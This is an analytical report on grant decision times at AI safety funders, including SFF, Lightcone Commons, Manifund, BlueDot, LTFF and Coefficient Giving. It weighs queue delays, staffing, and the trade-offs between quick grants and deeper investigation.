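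*SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by another recommender, calls the process slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders. Its author still thinks the decisions were moderately good and probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have with the same budget. Mowshowitz considers the post's specific criticisms valid but still views SFF positively. The chief executive of the company that runs SFF has acknowledged that the 2026 process delayed decisions.

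### Lightspeed Grants and its successor

Lightspeed Grants used the S-process in 2023 but added quick individual grants and a clear decision date. Oliver Habryka, whose team ran it, says every applicant heard within two weeks whether they would get a quick grant. The remaining decisions came at the announced deadline or perhaps a week or two later. Hepburn remembered the wait as longer than expected but praised how the team handled it.

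More money arrived after the decisions, and the team reversed some of its rejections. A funder can therefore reject applicants before it knows its final budget, as long as it is willing to reconsider the ones it nearly funded.

Lightspeed distributed about $10 million. It paid five evaluators $20,000 each and used roughly eight months of staff time. Habryka estimated that his team would need about $500,000 a year to run such rounds again, or 5 percent of the total if they gave out $10 million a year. He said that funding this work was a major obstacle, and that a lawsuit from FTX made it awkward to distribute millions of dollars.

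In July 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors share applications and evaluators. It charges donors 5 percent on top of their grants to pay for the work. Its first round closed on 23 August, with recommendations due around 23 October. According to Manifund, Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in that round. By 1 November it had published no results, though one grantee had announced an award. It now aims for monthly rounds, and Habryka hopes to reduce the average decision time to two or three weeks.

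Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can ignore applications outside their field, which should relieve the overload Mowshowitz describes. But an application outside every evaluator's field might get only an initial screening. Mowshowitz recommends the platform, but he isn't neutral, because he is one of its evaluators, who receive 2 percent of the money they direct.

### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund has given budgets to regrantors since 2023. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026, an average of about $15,000. Manifund (2025) says that, when needed, it can get money into a bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends a grant. That doesn't include the time the regrantor takes to choose a project. Manifund's staff have conceded that regrantors are less active than the staff would like and that many grants go out late in the year.

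Regrantors can decide quickly because they often know the applicant. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and three other regrantors gave $143,200 to a team led by Jesse Hoogland, which wanted to study how structure develops inside neural networks during training. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, so he already knew things that a stranger would have needed time to find out. The team became Timaeus, a research organisation that later received $500,000 from SFF.

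In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025), who works for Manifund, counts this grant among Manifund's best. Hoogland told Richardson that the money let the team start months earlier. Richardson thinks the team would probably have found other funding anyway, so the benefit was mostly the earlier start and some extra security.

Manifund (2026) values the same grant much more highly. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its $143,000 stake has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had budgeted for regranting since 2023. This calculation uses how much a later funder gave to measure how much good the grant did. Manifund also singled out the most successful of several hundred grants after seeing the results.

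Some quick grants worked out less well. Neel Nanda and another regrantor gave $9,000 towards Gavin Leech's updated review of AI safety research. The review came out, but the planned version for policymakers never appeared, and the review got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous edition. Richardson still approves of the grant, but Nanda is less enthusiastic.

Manifund calls a regrant a poor fit when larger funders should already know about the recipient. For example, it is less excited about Hubinger's grant to MATS, an established training programme for researchers, than about his grants to people he mentored there. This is a sensible test of whether a quick grant was needed, but it doesn't measure how often the regrantors misjudged a project. Manifund wrote these reviews while raising money for more regranting, and it didn't compare the regrantors' choices with those a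 slower process would have made.

One of the regrantors has led the Falcon Fund on Manifund since April 2026. The fund tells applicants to expect a decision in about a week, and most of its grants are between $25,000 and $150,000. By late September it had made only five grants, worth $140,000 in total, so it is too early to judge the fund.

### BlueDot's small grants

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes far more grants than any of these funds. Its Rapid Grants pay up to $20,000 and take about 15 minutes to apply for. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* gives an average decision time of five days. Its *Grants* describes three programmes that offer larger sums but take longer. Manifund gives the average decision time for career transition grants. The figures are from November 2026.

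| BlueDot programme | Grants made | Total | Average grant | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | about 1,360 | $4.3 million | $3,200 | about 5 days |
| Career transition | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,000 | about 12 days |
| Media | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 | about 4 weeks |
| Seed (new projects and organisations) | 19 | $1.5 million | $79,000 | about 4 weeks |

A mistaken Rapid Grant usually wastes a few thousand dollars. All 1,360 together cost about as much as eight average grants from SFF's 2026 Main Round, so BlueDot can accept a fair number of failures. But $3,200 won't support a researcher for six months, so applicants who need a salary have to use one of the slower programmes, which are still much quicker than the S-process.

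BlueDot also knows something about many applicants before they apply. It says people who have taken or taught its courses, or are active in the field, are more likely to get a Rapid Grant. Knowing applicants helps it decide in five days, but puts outsiders at the same disadvantage that Mowshowitz noticed at SFF. BlueDot doesn't publish how many applications it rejects, so nobody outside BlueDot can tell how large that disadvantage is.

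## Why have Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund taken longer, and what does the time buy?

LTFF became slow mainly because applications grew much faster than its staff's available hours. In her 2023 announcement that she was stepping down as chair, Bergal reported that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Over the same period, its grants rose from 34 to 263 a year. The fund managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on top of their main jobs, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee.

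LTFF made half of its decisions between January 2022 and April 2023 in 29 days or less, while its mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. A few very long waits can raise the mean well above the median. If nine applicants wait 29 days and a tenth waits 279, the median is 29 days and the mean is 54. LTFF's record probably looked a little like that, since Bergal said the fund had taken a very long time over a small number of applications. Most applicants got a fairly quick answer, but none could tell in advance whether they would face a very long wait, and Hepburn objects to that uncertainty.

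### How much of the wait was queue time?

Under Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of items waiting equals their arrival rate times their mean wait. LTFF received 878 applications a year, or about 2.4 a day. Multiplying by 54 days gives an average backlog of roughly 130 applications.

This is only an illustration, because the arrival rate covers one year and the mean covers the fund's whole history. The law also assumes a fairly steady backlog, and LTFF's was probably growing. But the result is plausible, because Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, said in early 2024 that LTFF had more than 100 applications in progress.

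LTFF didn't publish how many hours it spent on each application, but the staffing figures allow a rough upper estimate. If ten managers each worked ten hours every week of the year, which is a generous assumption, they would have had 5,200 hours in total, or less than six hours per application. The average wait was 54 days, so nearly all of it must have been time in the queue.

An application could wait for a busy person at each step of its review, not only the first. A manager evaluated it, often after writing to the applicant and checking references. Other managers then voted, the chair reviewed the evaluation, outside advisers looked at it, and some grants also needed a lawyer. Bergal counted herself among the bottlenecks because she assigned the applications, tracked the deadlines and gave a second opinion on those that only one manager had read.

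By 2023 most applications had only one such reader, and the managers discussed grants much less than before. LTFF therefore seems to have reviewed applications less thoroughly while taking longer to answer them. With a larger staff, it could have reviewed them faster and more thoroughly.

Some of the delay involved more thought. After FTX collapsed, LTFF had more applicants and less money, and one manager believed that the higher stakes led to more deliberation over each grant. But the fund also held some applications, including AISS's, in case more donations arrived, and this waiting didn't help anyone understand the projects better.

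It is less clear how much early rejections would have shortened the queue. Zhang guessed in 2022 that more than half of applications might deserve no serious consideration, whereas Parikh said in early 2024 that fewer than 10 percent of the past month's applications were obvious rejections. The two may have used different standards, or the applications may have improved. If Parikh's figure was typical, early rejections would have left most of the queue in place.

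### The eight-week promise

LTFF's website said the fund would respond within eight weeks, and typically within four. In 2023 a critic on the EA Forum complained that the fund was missing its deadline and that applicants then had to send several emails to learn what was happening.

The averages support the complaint. If half the answers had come within 29 days and the rest within 56, the mean could not have exceeded 42.5 days. If the two figures describe similar periods, a mean of 54 days implies that some applicants waited well beyond eight weeks.

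The critic wanted LTFF to publish its actual waiting times, and doubted that a fund with these problems could serve as an alternative to Open Philanthropy. One manager thought the criticism was fair. Parikh agreed that the fund should set more accurate expectations, but said he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and SFF. He pointed out that LTFF, with mostly part-time staff, had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in 16 months and recommended about $13 million across more than 300 grants. An experienced fundraiser added that traditional foundations probably take three to six months on average. These points are a good answer to the complaint that LTFF was unusually slow, but applicants had planned around eight weeks because the fund told them to.

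### The EA Infrastructure Fund dispute

A similar dispute arose in March 2024 over the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports projects for the effective altruism community. A psychotherapist had applied on 20 October 2023 for a small grant to treat people in that community for free, and gave 24 November as a hard deadline. He stopped taking new clients for the time being, to leave room in case he got the grant. He had no answer by the deadline. In December Parikh wrote that an update would come within days, and later that he expected to decide that week.

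On 30 January Parikh told the applicant that the fund was interested in a grant on different terms, subject to legal review. The applicant took this as a yes and stopped accepting clients altogether. In late February he learned that the lawyers were still reviewing the grant. By 8 March he had sent 35 emails to three managers, and he published his account.

Parikh apologised for the poor communication. He said he had given aims, not firm promises, and that the January email had rejected the original proposal because he didn't think the fund could show the public benefit required by charity law. The manager who evaluated the application also apologised, and said the fund had probably had the equivalent of a quarter of a full-time employee over the previous three months.

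That manager finished his recommendation on 30 November, 41 days after the application arrived. Legal questions and unanswered emails took up the other 99 days. Several commenters rightly thought the applicant had been unwise to act on an expression of interest. But others said they had also faced long waits and poor communication, and a fund with many first-time applicants should expect some of them to misread a hopeful email.

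Parikh replied to the complaints with figures for all of EA Funds. Applications submitted in the previous 90 days had a mean decision time of 25 days and a median of 20. A commenter pointed out that an application submitted in the last 90 days can't have waited longer than 90 days, so the figures left out every case like the psychotherapist's. He suggested using applications that were at least three months old, giving several percentiles, and stating how many applicants still had no answer.

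### The return to rounds and the closure of LTFF

Bergal had suggested returning to rounds as one way to relieve the managers, who could then plan for a busy few weeks instead of tracking hundreds of separate deadlines. When the Long-Term Future Fund tried this for early 2025, it also hoped to reset its funding standard by comparing applications with each other. It aimed to answer everyone already in the queue by 1 February, but it would tell most of the promising applicants to wait for the round. A strong project that had applied in November might therefore wait until the end of March. Urgent projects could use a fast track, but its bar was substantially higher, so they could lose grants they would have won in the round.

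LTFF is now closing, so it no longer has an ordinary response time. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) assigns about $2.8 million to existing applications and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund. LTFF has passed its pending applications to Lightcone Commons where applicants agreed, and says it will answer every applicant either way. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can expects LTFF's managers to allocate the last of the money in a final round in late 2026. EA Funds has given the new fund a full-time head, but warns that answers will be slower in the first months. Its first quarterly report is due before the end of the year.

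LTFF's delays were mainly due to its part-time staffing. A full-time team should fix that, but the part-time staffing was partly deliberate. According to the closure announcement, LTFF wanted decisions made by people who spent most of their week running organisations or doing research, because full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep knowledge of a field. Applicants waited longer so that better-informed people could judge their proposals. It is hard to say whether the judgments were better, especially since these experts had so few hours for each application.

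### What Open Philanthropy does with the time

Open Philanthropy had full-time grantmakers, so part-time work can't explain its pace. It also does more before making a grant. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* says that an investigator usually begins with a conversation and a short note to senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator studies what the applicant plans to do, why it would matter, what might go wrong and how the applicant would use grants of different sizes. The investigator then writes a longer case for senior staff to approve. A separate funding partner does the legal checks and pays the grant. It has paid over 99.5 percent of the grants that reached that point.

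Before Open Philanthropy was renamed in November 2025, its application form for projects that train people for AI safety work or bring them into it gave a decision time of three months or less for most applications. Applicants who wanted more than $500,000 were told to expect the full three months, or longer in complex cases. A team member said a small request would probably take much less time, and wished the team were faster in general. An earlier Open Philanthropy page gave a target of eight weeks in most cases and six in some programmes.

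Coefficient Giving still expects to make most decisions within three months, but the current version, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, no longer mentions $500,000. The stated wait is therefore longer than the earlier eight-week aim, though both figures are expectations rather than measured times.

Coefficient Giving was quicker to reject people in AI governance, where it ran an open call until January 2026. Applicants began with a form that took about an hour, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* aimed to answer everyone within three weeks and most people within one. Those who passed spent two to six hours on a full proposal. Combining this call with the general process gives the following stages:

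| Stage | Stated or measured time |
|---|---|
| Answer to the one-hour form | Most within 1 week, all within 3 |
| Answer to the full proposal | Within 3 weeks, usually much sooner |
| Investigation | 1–3 months, or 4–6 if complex |
| Approval by senior staff | Often 1–2 weeks |
| Payment to a US nonprofit | Median of 22 days in 2024 |

At the slow end, an ordinary grant would take about five and a half months from the first form to payment, even if the applicant wrote the full proposal in a day. Most rejected applicants would hear within a week. The largest AI safety funder therefore already aimed to give early rejections while keeping a long review for projects it might fund. It saved time by giving most rejected applicants no feedback.

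Coefficient estimates that a typical investigation takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time but gives no figure for the investigator's, so queue time is harder to estimate than at LTFF. Some of the three months must be spent on conversations and checks, and some on waiting while the investigator works on other grants. Certain senior staff have small budgets for grants that skip the standard approval, so Coefficient doesn't think every grant needs the full process.

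### The 2026 argument about grantmakers

Coefficient Giving closed the governance call to free its staff for active grantmaking, which means identifying a missing project and recruiting someone to run it. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a grantmaking team there, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a shortage of grantmakers was holding back the whole field. Coefficient expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work that year from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and was advising dozens of other donors. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He wrote that hiring one fewer person usually meant this money would go unspent for another year.

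Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated applications for SFF, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations, including the AI evaluation group METR, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF hires temporary evaluators who move millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two. Alexander argued that either this works and Coefficient should be able to do it too, or SFF is doing harm and should stop.

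Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can still have a funding gap. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient to avoid depending on a single donor. It may have a use for more money, but not one that meets Coefficient's standard. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the time to check again every few months, or may not have reached it in the queue. He also knew private information that made him doubt some of SFF's grantees, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices. He added that most of the new staff time on his team would go to strategy and active grantmaking, which takes far longer than responding to applications as SFF does.

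This answers Alexander's dilemma, since SFF's grants could do some good and still fall below Coefficient's standard. It doesn't fully explain why money should go unspent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grantmaker has 300 hours. Creating one new organisation would take all 300 hours and $3 million, and would do 30 units of good. The same hours would be enough for 15 quick top-ups for existing grantees, which would cost $30 million and do 60 units of good. The top-ups would do twice as much good per hour as the new organisation, but only a fifth as much per dollar.

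Choosing the new organisation leaves $27 million for later, and is the better choice if that money eventually does more than 30 units of good, or about 1.1 per million dollars. If staff are just as busy next year, the money may go unspent again. So a funder that is short of staff but not money should lower its standard for grants that take few hours. If it expects much better uses for the money next year, it can keep its standard high, but then a year's delay does less harm than Muehlhauser suggests.

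One commenter asked why Coefficient couldn't lower its standard of rigour instead of hiring, since its grantmakers spend a good deal of time forming their own detailed views of each grant. A grantmaker replied that AI safety funders already seemed to require less rigorous investigations than a year before, but stressed that this was a personal impression.

Others doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. One estimated about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, which didn't sound like an impossible load. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could be working in the field if someone funded them. Grantmakers also help existing grantees hire, plan and expand, so even a renewal can take real work.

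Coefficient's hiring standards are also part of the explanation. It received more than 1,500 applications for these jobs, and Muehlhauser said it often ended hiring rounds with fewer people than planned because too few candidates met its bar. He defended the bar partly by saying that managers have little time to supervise new staff. Several readers thought hiring a somewhat weaker grantmaker would be better than leaving millions of dollars unspent. But a bad hire, like a bad grant, can do harm beyond the money wasted, especially if that person is to direct $30 million.

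In his closure announcement, Parikh also doubts that evaluators' hours are the largest bottleneck to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the field more urgently needs to notice important ideas that others have underrated and act on them decisively.

### Does active grantmaking justify the time?

If there is plenty of money and few strong applicants, hiring more people to read applications won't help much. The case for more grantmakers then depends on whether they can help create good new organisations. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post made this point and asked for evidence, since building a field is usually very hard. Another commenter thought that a talented person would often do more by founding one organisation than by persuading others to found two.

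Muehlhauser said the approach had gone well so far, largely through founders from outside Coefficient's existing networks, but he gave no success rate. A reply to the sceptics listed some possible successes but called the overall picture confused. EA Funds takes the opposite approach with the Transformative AI Fund, arguing that a funder that starts from its own view of what should exist will miss projects it never thought of, and that open applications will find some of them. The two approaches can coexist, but each takes staff time from the other, as the end of the governance call showed.

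### Is there evidence that deeper review picks better grants?

No one seems to have published a comparison of the grants AI safety funders chose after long reviews with those they chose after short ones. Bergal saw no particular reason to think LTFF's grantmaking had got worse by 2023, although by then a single manager was reviewing most applications. This is only weak evidence against the value of extra readers, because she was giving an impression rather than measured results. Muehlhauser points out that Coefficient's staff have followed the results of their grants for more than a decade. That is a reason to trust experienced grantmakers, but they might judge just as well in a week.

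A commenter argued for care in grantmaking by citing Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which many people in AI safety now see as a mistake. The grant is weak evidence that investigation prevents such mistakes, because it came from the funder best known for careful investigation.

Funders also publish few records that would show what the extra time achieves. Open Philanthropy rejected the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, after months of discussion. Its email gave reasons, including doubts about the group's political skill, but no scores or benchmarks. The group's director argued that funders should score applications against written criteria, as many traditional foundations do. One grantmaker objected that applicants would chase the scores, for example by arranging pointless meetings with congressional staff. A funder could avoid that by keeping the scores private.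 If it scored each application after the first reading and again after the investigation, it would at least know how often three months of work changed its assessment.

Investigation can also be worthwhile when it doesn't change the decision. An investigator may find that a project needs a different budget or a narrower aim, and Coefficient Giving sometimes makes such changes to proposals before approving them. One of its grantmakers worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent security problems, and Heron then built programmes to address them. But grantmakers could give much of this help after a first payment, so it doesn't always need to delay funding.
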